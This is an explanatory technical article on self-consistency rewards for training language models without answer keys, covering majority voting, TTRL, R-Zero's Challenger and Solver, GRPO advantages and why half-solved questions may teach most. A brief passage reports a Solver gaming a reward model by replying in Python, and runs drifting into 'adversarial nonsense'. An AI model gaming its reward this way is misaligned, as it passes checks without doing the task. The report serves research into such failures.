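# How self-consistency rewards match question difficulty to a model's ability

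## What is a self-consistency reward, and how can a model train without answers?

A self-consistency reward is a training signal based on how much a language model's own answers to the same question agree. Training a model to reason usually requires an answer key, because a program can't reward the model for writing 108 unless someone already knows that 108 is the solution. With a self-consistency reward, the model instead answers the question several times, and a program counts how often each final answer appears and calculates the reward from those counts.

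Researchers use such counts in two settings. In one, people supply questions without answers. In the other, people supply neither, and one copy of the model (the Challenger) writes questions for another copy (the Solver) to answer. The Challenger earns the most reward for questions on which the Solver's answers split. Researchers use these methods because producing good questions with checked answers takes a lot of human work. However, a program that counts answers can detect only whether they agree, not whether they are correct.

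### Voting over several attempts

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes three machine-written attempts at a short word problem. A family orders an appetizer for $10 and four main courses at $20 each, then tips 20% of the total. How much do they spend? The food costs $90 and the tip is $18, so the answer is $108. Two of the attempts reached $108. The third left out the appetizer, calculated the tip on the main courses alone and got $96.

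The attempts differ because a language model draws each next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. A rollout is one complete run from question to final answer. A simple program then extracts only the final answer from each rollout, for instance by taking the first number after the phrase "The answer is". The majority answer is the most frequent final answer, and it doesn't need more than half the votes. If five rollouts give 108, 108, 96, 90 and 100, the majority answer is 108 with two votes. The agreement share is the fraction of rollouts that give the majority answer, which is 0.4 here.

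Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way to get better answers from a trained model without further training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% when it wrote one answer by always choosing the most likely next word, and 74.4% when it took a vote over 40 rollouts. They suggested that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different wrong answers. When they weighted each vote by the probability the model gave to that rollout, adjusted for length, the score was 74.1%, about the same as counting the votes equally.

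When rollouts produce only two answers, a majority vote is more accurate than a single attempt if each rollout is right more than half the time. Suppose the answers are 108, which is correct, and 96, and each rollout independently gives 108 with probability 0.6. A majority of five is then right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. If the probability is 0.4, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding votes lowers accuracy further. *Odds Law* (2026) identifies this threshold of one half with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about committees.

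Most arithmetic questions allow many wrong answers, and this relaxes the condition a good deal. A model that reaches 108 on only 30% of its attempts can still win the vote if the remaining 70% falls evenly on ten different wrong amounts, since each of those gets 7%. The correct answer has to be the most common one, and that is all. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound that shows how fast the vote settles. Let γ be the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up, let m be the number of possible answers, and draw K independent rollouts. The vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

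1 − (m − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2).

If the model answers 108 half the time, 96 a fifth of the time, and one of two other amounts the rest of the time, then γ is 0.3 and m is 4. The bound then gives at least an 83% chance that 108 is the most common answer among 64 rollouts, and at least a 99% chance with 128. The true probabilities are higher because the bound is loose.

That formula concerns the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Separate rollouts are independent draws, but they all come from one model. If that model has a habit of tipping only on the main courses, the habit raises the probability of 96 in every draw. If 96 becomes the most likely answer, more rollouts make it more likely to win the vote. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier" for this reason. For both models they tested, wrong answers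 outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the competition problems in MATH-500.

### Replacing the answer key

A vote over 40 rollouts takes 40 times as much compute as one attempt, for every question. Training the model to be as accurate in one attempt as it is by voting would save that compute. Huang and colleagues tried this in 2022. They drew 32 rollouts from PaLM-540B for each training question, kept those that ended in the majority answer, and trained the model to imitate them. Its GSM8K score, with voting both before and after training, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They used no answer key, and acknowledged that the majority answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". On the GSM8K training questions, at least, answers with more votes were more often right, so the wrong answers that were kept tended to have fewer votes.

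Current systems mostly use reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The model produces a rollout, a program gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for cases where a program can check the result against something known. The check replaces a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which outputs people would prefer. For the restaurant bill, the program simply compares the model's number with 108 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

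In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model by rewarding correct final answers and correct formatting, without human examples of reasoning. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But this kind of training needs a known answer or a set of tests for every question.

The majority-vote reward removes that requirement with one substitution. The program takes the majority answer from the Solver's rollouts and treats it as if it were the key:

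reward = 1 if the rollout's final answer equals the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

An answer that replaces a missing label in this way is called a pseudo-label. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method based on this rule. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers.

### A group of five rollouts, worked by hand

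A reward of 1 or 0 does not settle how hard to push the model. For that, training needs a comparison with what the model usually does on the same question. Some older methods train a second network to estimate the usual reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the comparison from the other rollouts in the group. If G rollouts on one question earn rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

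A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose we add two invented attempts at the restaurant bill to the three printed ones. One is also correct, and the other leaves out the tip and gives 90. The majority answer is 108, with three of the five votes, so the mean reward is 0.6. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula for the standard deviation that divides by the group size. Here the result is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.49.

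| Rollout | Working | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 × 1.2 | 108 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | 80 + 16, appetizer forgotten | 96 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 3 | 90 + 18 | 108 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 4 | 10 + 80, tip forgotten | 90 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 5 | 10 + 80 + 18 | 108 | 1 | +0.82 |

Every word in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update therefore makes each step of rollouts 1, 3 and 5 somewhat more probable and each step of rollouts 2 and 4 less probable, including the sound steps in rollout 2. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. After enough updates, a single attempt at the bill gives 108 more often than three times in five.

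An answer key would have produced the same table, because the majority-vote reward and the verifiable reward are identical for every rollout when the majority answer is correct. In that case, the Solver loses nothing by training without answers. If three rollouts had answered 96 and one had answered 108, the same arithmetic would have pushed the Solver toward 96, the wrong answer. If all five had answered 108, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the Solver would have learned nothing from the question.

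### What happened when TTRL dropped the key

Zuo and colleagues applied the method to one benchmark at a time. For each question, the model generated 64 rollouts to determine the majority answer, and GRPO then trained the model on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. However, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo, which is weaker at mathematics, fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

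A model trained only on its own majority votes can become more accurate than its initial vote. On AMC, another contest set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single attempts ended up, on average, more than 20 points more accurate than its initial vote. This is partly because the program retakes the vote throughout training, so a model that improves on some questions also produces better majority answers for later updates. On MATH-500, the learning curve came close to that of a model trained on the same questions with the real answers.

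A finding in *DeepSeekMath* makes that last result less surprising. With rewards based on known answers, reinforcement learning made the majority of a model's attempts right more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. This evidence, from one 7-billion-parameter model and two benchmarks, suggests that much of the benefit came from raising the frequency of correct answers the model could already reach. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote can provide a fair amount of the same benefit, if the correct answer is already the most common one.

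### Grading answers and measuring questions

TTRL uses agreement only to grade the Solver's answers. People chose the questions, and the difficulty of those questions affects how much the model improves. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by its five difficulty levels and trained a small model on each level separately, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest. They point out that TTRL has no mechanism for selecting questions to suit the model.

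Once a model writes its own questions, the training process needs a way to select the useful ones. Rewarding the Challenger whenever the Solver's answers agree would let it keep writing questions like "2 + 2", while rewarding it whenever they disagree would let it write nonsense. The useful questions lie on the frontier, where the Solver gets them right sometimes but not reliably, so practice can still change the outcome. The restaurant bill is on the frontier for a Solver that reaches 108 three times in five, but it is too easy for one that always reaches 108 and too hard for one that never does.

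Agreement also measures how hard a question is for this particular Solver. Grading compares rollouts on one question, while measuring difficulty reduces each group of rollouts to a single number, the agreement share, and compares questions by it. Huang and colleagues had already used this number in their 2022 self-improvement work, but in the opposite direction. When their model invented extra questions, they kept only those with a highly confident answer. That makes sense for imitation, which needs clean examples, but it favours questions the model can already answer.

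In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) rewarded the Challenger, which they call a proposer, for questions of intermediate difficulty, where some but not all of the Solver's answers match. The proposer starts from a single prompt that names a topic and writes questions such as 563 + 247 − 189. The researchers decided against having it supply answers, because both roles run on the same model and there is no reason to trust one over the other. For programming questions, the proposer writes tests instead, because testing a solution is often easier than writing one. Training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A control run that rewarded only correct formatting reached 83% and 55%, so most of the gain on equations may have had little to do with the vote.

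The names Challenger and Solver come from *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Both start as copies of one model, and each trains in turn while the other stays fixed. The Solver earns the majority-vote reward. The Challenger earns an uncertainty reward, which is highest when the agreement share is one half. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists Proposer and Questioner as other names for the Challenger, and Reasoner as another name for the Solver.

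*R-Zero* calls the agreement share the Solver's "empirical accuracy", and Yu and colleagues write it as a success rate. Both names can mislead, because true accuracy is the fraction of rollouts that are correct, which nobody can compute without the answer. Suppose five attempts at the restaurant bill give 96, 96, 96, 108 and 90. The agreement share is still 0.6, as in the table above, so the Challenger's reward is unchanged. But only one attempt is correct, so true accuracy has dropped from 0.6 to 0.2.

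The agreement share equals true accuracy whenever the majority answer is correct. When the majority answer is wrong, which is a label error, the agreement share measures how often the model gives that wrong answer, and true accuracy can be at most the remaining share. For example, the Challenger earns the most when the agreement share is one half. True accuracy is then one half if the majority answer is correct, but can be anywhere from zero to one half if it is wrong.

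## How does the reward steer questions toward half agreement?

In each round of R-Zero, the Challenger first learns to write questions on which about half of the Solver's answers agree, and then the Solver trains on a filtered set of those questions. The Challenger writes many questions, a program scores each one from the Solver's answers, and GRPO makes questions like the high-scoring ones more likely. The Challenger receives neither the Solver's answers nor advice on how to change a question.

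### Training the Challenger

Huang and colleagues freeze the Solver at the start of each round, so a question that splits the Solver's answers at one update will split them in much the same way at the next.

The Challenger receives the same prompt every time. The prompt asks for a new competition-mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, together with its final answer. The reward makes no use of that final answer. As *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) notes, the label comes from the Solver's vote instead. If the Challenger leaves out the tags that mark where a question begins and ends, it earns 0. Otherwise the Solver answers the question ten times, and the program calculates the agreement share p and the uncertainty reward:

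uncertainty reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

The vertical bars stand for the distance between p and one half. Huang and colleagues aim for one half because they expect the Solver to learn most there. They call p an accuracy, but it measures only agreement. In *Agent0*, Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same formula and call p "self-consistency", which describes it better.

| Matching answers out of 10 | Agreement share p | Uncertainty reward | Passes the later filter? |
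|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | No |

GRPO then compares questions in groups of four, just as it compares a Solver's rollouts. Suppose the four questions have 10, 9, 7 and 5 matching answers. Their rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.45, and their advantages are about −1.17, −0.65, +0.39 and +1.43. The update makes the wording of the last two questions more probable and that of the first two less probable. The first two were the easiest, so the update moves the Challenger toward harder questions. If the four had 1, 2, 3 and 5 matching answers, the update would move it toward easier ones.

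A question that produces ten different answers, even a nonsense question, earns slightly more than one that produces ten identical answers. The agreement share p can't reach zero, because the most common answer always matches itself. When all ten of the Solver's answers differ, the most common answer has just one vote, so p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2. If the other three questions in a group of four all have unanimous answers, GRPO gives this question an advantage of +1.73, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences. Drawing more answers would shrink the problem, since with m answers the lowest possible share is 1/m, which earns a reward of 2/m.

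### The penalty for repeating a question

A Challenger that finds one kind of question with half agreement could write it over and over. To discourage this, the program compares all the questions in a batch using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. It puts similar questions into clusters and subtracts each cluster's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it:

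final reward = max(0, uncertainty reward − cluster size / batch size).

In a batch of 128 questions, the repetition penalty is less than 0.01 for a question unlike any other and 0.5 for a question in a cluster of 64. Even if half of its answers agree, the clustered question gets a reward of only 0.5, less than the 0.59 for a distinctive question with seven matching answers. The penalty can therefore outweigh the incentive toward half agreement when the Challenger writes many similar questions. Because the penalty compares only wording, the restaurant bill question and a taxi fare question with the same steps could fall into different clusters.

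### Choosing the Solver's questions

After five updates to the Challenger, the program freezes it and draws 8,000 new questions from it. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the program keeps a question only if between 3 and 7 answers match the majority answer. The general condition is |p − 1/2| ≤ δ, where p is the share of answers that match the majority and δ is set to 0.25.

This filter removes questions with ten different answers, since one match is fewer than three. Huang and colleagues' second reason for the filter is that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed, or that the majority answer is unreliable. But the filter applies only to the Solver's training data, so the Challenger still earns 0.2 for a question with ten different answers.

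For each remaining question, the majority answer becomes the label. The Solver then trains for 15 updates, with five new rollouts per question and the majority-vote reward. The program takes the vote once, before this training begins, whereas TTRL retakes it throughout training. If the majority answer to the restaurant bill question was 96, 96 stays the label for the rest of the round, even if the Solver begins to answer 108 more often. The improved Solver becomes the frozen Solver of the next round, and the Challenger trains against it. The main experiments ran for three rounds.

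### How precisely can ten answers find the middle?

Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often the Solver would agree with itself. Suppose each answer independently has a 50% chance of matching some fixed answer. The chance that exactly five match is only about 25%, and every other count earns less than 1, so the expected reward is about 0.75. The result is the same if the Solver has two equally likely answers and the program picks the majority after the draw, because a six-to-four split earns the same reward whichever answer is ahead.

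The sampling also makes the peak flatter. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* gives R-Zero's formula using the exact probability of the Solver's most likely answer, which the agreement share approaches as the number of answers grows. The table compares that ideal reward with the average reward from ten answers.

| Chance that an answer matches | Reward with unlimited answers | Average reward with 10 answers |
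|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.20 |

With unlimited answers, moving a question from 60% to 50% agreement would raise the reward by 0.2. With ten answers, it raises the average reward by only about 0.05, while luck can change a single question's reward by far more. So the Challenger gets a clear signal to avoid questions that nearly always produce the same answer, but only a weak signal about which level of agreement near the middle to aim for.

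The filter is subject to the same kind of error. It rejects about 11% of questions whose true agreement rate is 50%. It also accepts about a third of those with 80% agreement and 7% of those with 90%, so a fair number of easy questions will get through if the Challenger writes many of them. Drawing 64 answers per question instead of ten would raise the average reward at 50% to about 0.90, but the Solver would have to write 512,000 answers instead of 80,000 for the 8,000 candidates.

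### Rewards with other shapes

R-Zero's reward rises in a straight line, then falls in another. Other researchers use different shapes, some of which push the Challenger toward much harder questions.

The simplest alternative is to reward the Challenger whenever the Solver does badly. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used one 3-billion-parameter model in both roles on open-ended instructions. A separate reward model scored the Solver's responses, and the Challenger's reward was the negative of the average score. This reward is highest for instructions the Solver always fails, so it doesn't peak at the frontier. After 1,000 iterations, one of the Challenger's instructions was to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a scuba tank with 12 litres of air.

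Rewarding failure alone can go badly wrong, but it doesn't always. Kuba and colleagues found that some runs eventually turned into "adversarial nonsense". In one common pattern, the Solver replied to most requests in Python because the reward model they were using at the time scored that highly. They responded by having the original model rate the quality of each exchange on a seven-point scale and adding the rating to both roles' rewards. In their main comparison, which used a different reward model, the rating made little difference. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model when the rating was included and 40.1% when it wasn't, while an unchanged model would win about a third.

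*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also rewards the Challenger for the Solver's failures, but gives no reward for tasks the Solver never solves. The tasks involve short programs. In one type, the Challenger writes a program and an input, and the Solver predicts the output. Running the program gives the correct output, so the success rate s measures true accuracy, not agreement. The Challenger earns 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt fails.

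Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula favours tasks the Solver can barely do. One success in ten earns 0.9, while five earn 0.5. Sampling makes the preference less extreme, because a very hard task often produces no successes at all and then earns nothing. With n attempts, the average reward is

1 − s − (1 − s)^n.

For ten attempts, this is highest when the Solver succeeds about 23% of the time.

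The same rule would fail badly if p replaced s, because ten different answers give an agreement share of 0.1 and therefore the highest possible reward, 1 − p = 0.9. Running code separates a hard task that the Solver occasionally solves from one it never solves, but counting matching answers doesn't. That is a good reason for an agreement-based reward to fall again when agreement is low.

Chen and colleagues give the Challenger a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers match, and 0 if they all match or all differ. With ten answers, anything from two to nine matches gets the full reward, so the reward doesn't favor questions in the middle of that range. The average reward does fall for very easy questions, because all ten answers match more often. A question whose answers match 90% of the time gives a mixed result in about 65% of draws, and one at 99% does so in about 10%. In the examples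 Chen and colleagues print from their arithmetic run, the Challenger moved from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 steps, which suggests that even this flat reward can move it away from easy questions.

Another option keeps the peak at one half but makes it broader. In Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, the Challenger reads a web page and writes a question with a reference answer, and the Solver answers without seeing the page. Here p is the fraction of answers that match the reference. If each answer counts as 1 or 0, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is greatest at one half, where it equals 0.25. The reward is

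exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

A question with three or seven matches out of ten earns 0.92 under this formula, compared with 0.6 in R-Zero. According to Yu and colleagues, SPICE, an earlier system that writes questions from a fixed collection of documents, uses the same curve.

*D2Evo* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) replaces the peak with a target band. Like R-Zero, it measures the share p of ten rollouts that agree with the majority answer, and it gives a reward of 1 when p is from 0.4 to 0.6. Below the band the reward is (p/0.4)², and above it the reward is ((1 − p)/0.4)². The band makes sense because ten answers do little to distinguish 50% agreement from 60%. The new formula also lowers the reward for ten different answers from 0.2 to about 0.06.

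The table shows each formula's results for ten answers, although some of the systems draw a different number. The results for Language Self-Play are based on the assumption that each response scores 1 or 0.

| System | What the answers must match | 0 match | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Majority answer | – | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Majority answer | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
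| D2Evo | Majority answer | – | 0.06 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0 |
| WIST | Reference answer from a web page | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Absolute Zero | Result of running the code | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Language Self-Play | None; a reward model scores the response | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1 |

The benchmark scores of these systems are weak evidence of which shape is best, because the systems differ in many other ways. For example, D2Evo outscored R-Zero by 4.4 points on a 4-billion-parameter model in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. But they also showed the Challenger real questions of medium difficulty, trained the Solver on those questions with their human labels, and used GPT-5.2 to check the majority answers.

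### Adding a reward for tool use

The reward can also include goals besides half agreement. In Agent0, the Solver can write Python code while answering, run it and read the result. Xia and colleagues add a second term to the Challenger's reward, which grows with the number of times the Solver runs code, up to four. A question can therefore score higher by requiring code, even if it is no closer to half agreement. Over three rounds, the average number of code runs per question rose from 1.65 to 2.60.

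Removing the tool term lowered the maths average of an 8-billion-parameter model from 58.2 to 48.7, below the 53.2 it scored with the tool before any training. This drop is hard to reconcile with R-Zero's gains on the same model, which came from the uncertainty reward without a tool. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* gives a reason to add another term to the reward in systems that use tools. It describes uncertainty as an "often unreliable proxy" for learning to use tools, since a question can confuse the Solver even when a tool wouldn't help.

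### Did training the Challenger help?

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on two Qwen3 models and on two OctoThinker models, which descend from Meta's Llama. They averaged scores across seven mathematics benchmarks, including AMC, AIME and GSM8K, and separately across three general reasoning benchmarks. As a control, they trained the Solver on questions from an untrained Challenger.

| Model | Maths: before | Maths: untrained Challenger | Maths: R-Zero | General: before | General: untrained Challenger | General: R-Zero |
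|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 | 26.34 | 28.52 | 31.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 | 31.98 | 31.29 | 34.50 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 | 7.47 | 10.04 | 11.12 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 | 11.70 | 21.30 | 23.00 |

The trained Challenger did better than the untrained one in all eight comparisons. Training the Challenger accounts for about two thirds of the 7.36-point gain in maths on Qwen3-4B, but only about a third of the 5.08-point gain on Qwen3-8B, where most of the improvement came from practising on self-written questions of any kind. Such practice also produced most of the large gain in general reasoning on OctoThinker-8B, where the untrained Challenger raised the score from 11.70 to 21.30.

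In their abstract, Huang and colleagues give different gains for the 4B model, 6.49 points in maths and 7.54 in general reasoning, instead of the 4.81 in the table for general reasoning. They also list two starting scores for this model on MMLU-Pro, one of the general benchmarks, with 50.58 in the main results and 37.38 in an appendix. Three other groups measured between 50.4 and 51.6, which supports the higher starting score and the smaller gain in general reasoning.

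The control shows that training the Challenger was useful, but it doesn't show that one half was the right target. The trained Challenger had both the uncertainty reward and the repetition penalty, and Huang and colleagues report no run in which they moved only the peak. When they removed the repetition penalty on Qwen3-4B, the general average fell from 31.15 to 28.73 and the maths average fell from 49.07 to 45.76, less than one point above the result with an untrained Challenger. (The full system's maths average was 49.93 in the main results.) Variety seems to matter at least as much as difficulty in these tests.

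Removing the filter lowered the maths average less, to 47.35, but the general average dropped to 26.69, almost back to the untrained model's 26.34. Huang and colleagues suggest that without the filter, the Solver trains on ambiguous and badly posed questions.

Zhang and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves and had each round's Solver answer the questions the Challenger wrote for it. The questions were spread fairly evenly over the range of difficulty, while D2Evo's were mostly of medium difficulty. This helps explain why the filter removes so many questions. The reward moves the Challenger in the right direction but doesn't concentrate its questions near half agreement. Five updates per round may be too few when the reward is noisy.

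Huang and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles. The shared model's average maths score peaked at 47.31 after the first round and then declined, while the separate models improved for three rounds and reached 49.12. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. In D2Evo, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that sharing one model raised the average maths score by 1.4 points for the 4B model and 2.2 points for the 8B model. Their version included real questions with known answers in every round, which may have kept the shared model from drifting.

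R-Zero's questions don't have to be about mathematics, and training on them can prepare a model for ordinary training on labelled questions. When Huang and colleagues removed "math" and similar restrictions from the Challenger's prompt, the 4B model's averages barely changed and the 8B model's rose by about half a point. When they followed R-Zero with training on labelled mathematics questions, the 4B model scored 2.35 points higher than with the labelled questions alone, and the 8B model 3.69 points higher.

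Other groups have rerun R-Zero as a baseline for their own methods, and two of them used the same seven maths benchmarks.

| Who ran R-Zero | Qwen3-4B: before | Qwen3-4B: after | Qwen3-8B: before | Qwen3-8B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 42.6 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 53.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 43.9 | 46.9 | 47.2 | 50.4 |
| Li and colleagues | 36.6 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |

Both reruns found gains, but their final scores were about three to four points lower than the original ones. The size of the gain also depends a lot on how each group tested the untrained model. Li and colleagues measured 75.9% on GSM8K for the untrained 4B model, while Huang and colleagues measured 87.8%. After R-Zero training, the two scores were only one point apart. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form.

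The timing of the gains also differed in Zhang and colleagues' rerun. Both Qwen3 models reached their best maths average after the first round, and two more rounds did not raise it. On Llama-3.1-8B, which Huang and colleagues had not tested, R-Zero lowered the average from 29.35 to 27.08.

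## Why should half-solved questions teach the most?

GRPO learns from differences between the rewards of rollouts on the same question, and those rewards vary most when 1s and 0s are equally common. This is a strong reason to avoid questions a model always or never solves, but a weaker reason to aim for questions it solves exactly half the time. The case for one half is easiest to examine when rewards come from a correct answer key, so p here is the model's true accuracy.

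### Variance, advantage and wasted rollouts

The variance of a reward is its average squared distance from its mean. A rollout earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the mean is p. The squared distance is (1 − p)² for a correct rollout and p² for a wrong one, which gives

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This equals 0.25 when p is one half, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

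GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and a wrong one gets −p/√(p(1 − p)). If the model solves a question 10% of the time, a correct rollout gets +3 and a wrong one −0.33. Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, average the sizes of these advantages, ignoring their signs:

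mean absolute advantage = 2p(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

The mean absolute advantage also peaks at 50% accuracy, but it falls more slowly than the variance. At 90% accuracy, the variance is 36% of its maximum, while the mean absolute advantage is still 60% of its maximum. For the five attempts at the restaurant bill, three of them correct, the mean absolute advantage is 0.98.

Small groups bring a further problem, because all the rollouts may earn the same reward, and then every advantage is zero. The chance that all G rollouts are correct is p^G, and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. The group carries no signal with probability

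p^G + (1 − p)^G.

R-Zero's Solver trains on five rollouts per question, and a question gives no signal when all five are right or all five are wrong. At 50% accuracy, the chance of this is 0.5⁵ + 0.5⁵, or about 6%. At 90% accuracy, it is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%.

| True accuracy | Variance | Mean absolute advantage | No signal, 5 rollouts | No signal, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 6% | under 0.01% |
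| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 17% | 0.3% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 0.80 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 59% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 95% | 85% |

The formula for the mean absolute advantage describes very large groups. For groups of five, the average is 0.86 at 50% accuracy and 0.34 at 90%, including the wasted groups. Small groups therefore strengthen the case for avoiding very easy and very hard questions, but they make much less difference between 30% and 70% accuracy.

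Many rollouts are wasted on questions written by people, too. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 questions from DAPO-17k, a set of maths problems with integer answers, and had two models attempt each one 50 times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on about 34% of the questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model on 25.8%.

### Does more variance mean a larger update?

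For each rollout, training calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. The advantage determines how strongly to push in that direction. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that for a simplified version of GRPO, the size of the average update on one question is

√(p(1 − p)) × the distance between the average gradients of correct and wrong rollouts.

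The square root peaks at 50% accuracy, but the distance varies from question to question. If the distance is three times as large for a question with 10% accuracy as for one with 50%, the harder question produces the larger update (0.3 × 3 = 0.9, against 0.5 × 1 = 0.5).

Mahrooghi and colleagues assume that the gradient for each word, or piece of a word, has a maximum size. This limits the size of the update to an amount proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when p is one half. Actual updates can fall anywhere below that limit, so a half-solved question may not produce the largest one. The researchers offer the analysis as a "simplified intuition" and not as a full account of training.

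### Distance from the best policy

Huang and colleagues justify R-Zero's reward with a different argument, which comes from *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025). Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) also use it to motivate their method, AdaRFT, in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*.

The argument starts from a common goal in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this trade-off multiplies the probability of every correct rollout by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The KL divergence from the starting model to that best policy is

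D = log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β.

If the model always succeeds or always fails, the multiplication changes nothing and D is zero. For other questions, Bae and colleagues derive the bound

D ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²).

The right-hand side is largest at one half, so they conclude that such questions offer the strongest learning signal.

The proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1 and drops the smaller terms, so the result is an approximation and not a strict bound. At 50% accuracy, the exact D is below the supposed minimum for every β. With β = 1, for example, D is 0.120, but the minimum is supposed to be 0.125.

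That error is tiny, but the approximation fails badly when β is small. With β at 0.01, the value of R-Zero's penalty coefficient, the formula gives a minimum of 1,250 for a half-solved question, while the exact D is about 49. The exact D also no longer peaks at 50% accuracy. It is about 94 for a question with 1% accuracy, 88 at 10%, 49 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Taken literally, the exact measure favours questions the model almost never solves.

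It would be a mistake to train mainly on those questions, because D measures how much the model has left to learn, not how quickly it will learn it. At 1% accuracy, five rollouts give no signal 95% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound "does not by itself prove" that learning progress is greatest at one half, and they treat that idea as an intuition to test. Huang and colleagues go further and describe R-Zero as theoretically motivated to produce a "maximally efficient curriculum", which the bound can't establish.

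### Signal, noise and speed

A large average update is of little use if individual updates vary wildly around it. Zhang, Mei and colleagues therefore study the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared size of the average gradient divided by the variance of its estimate. They analyse RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With N rollouts, where N is at least 3, they derive

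signal-to-noise ratio < 4N · p(1 − p)

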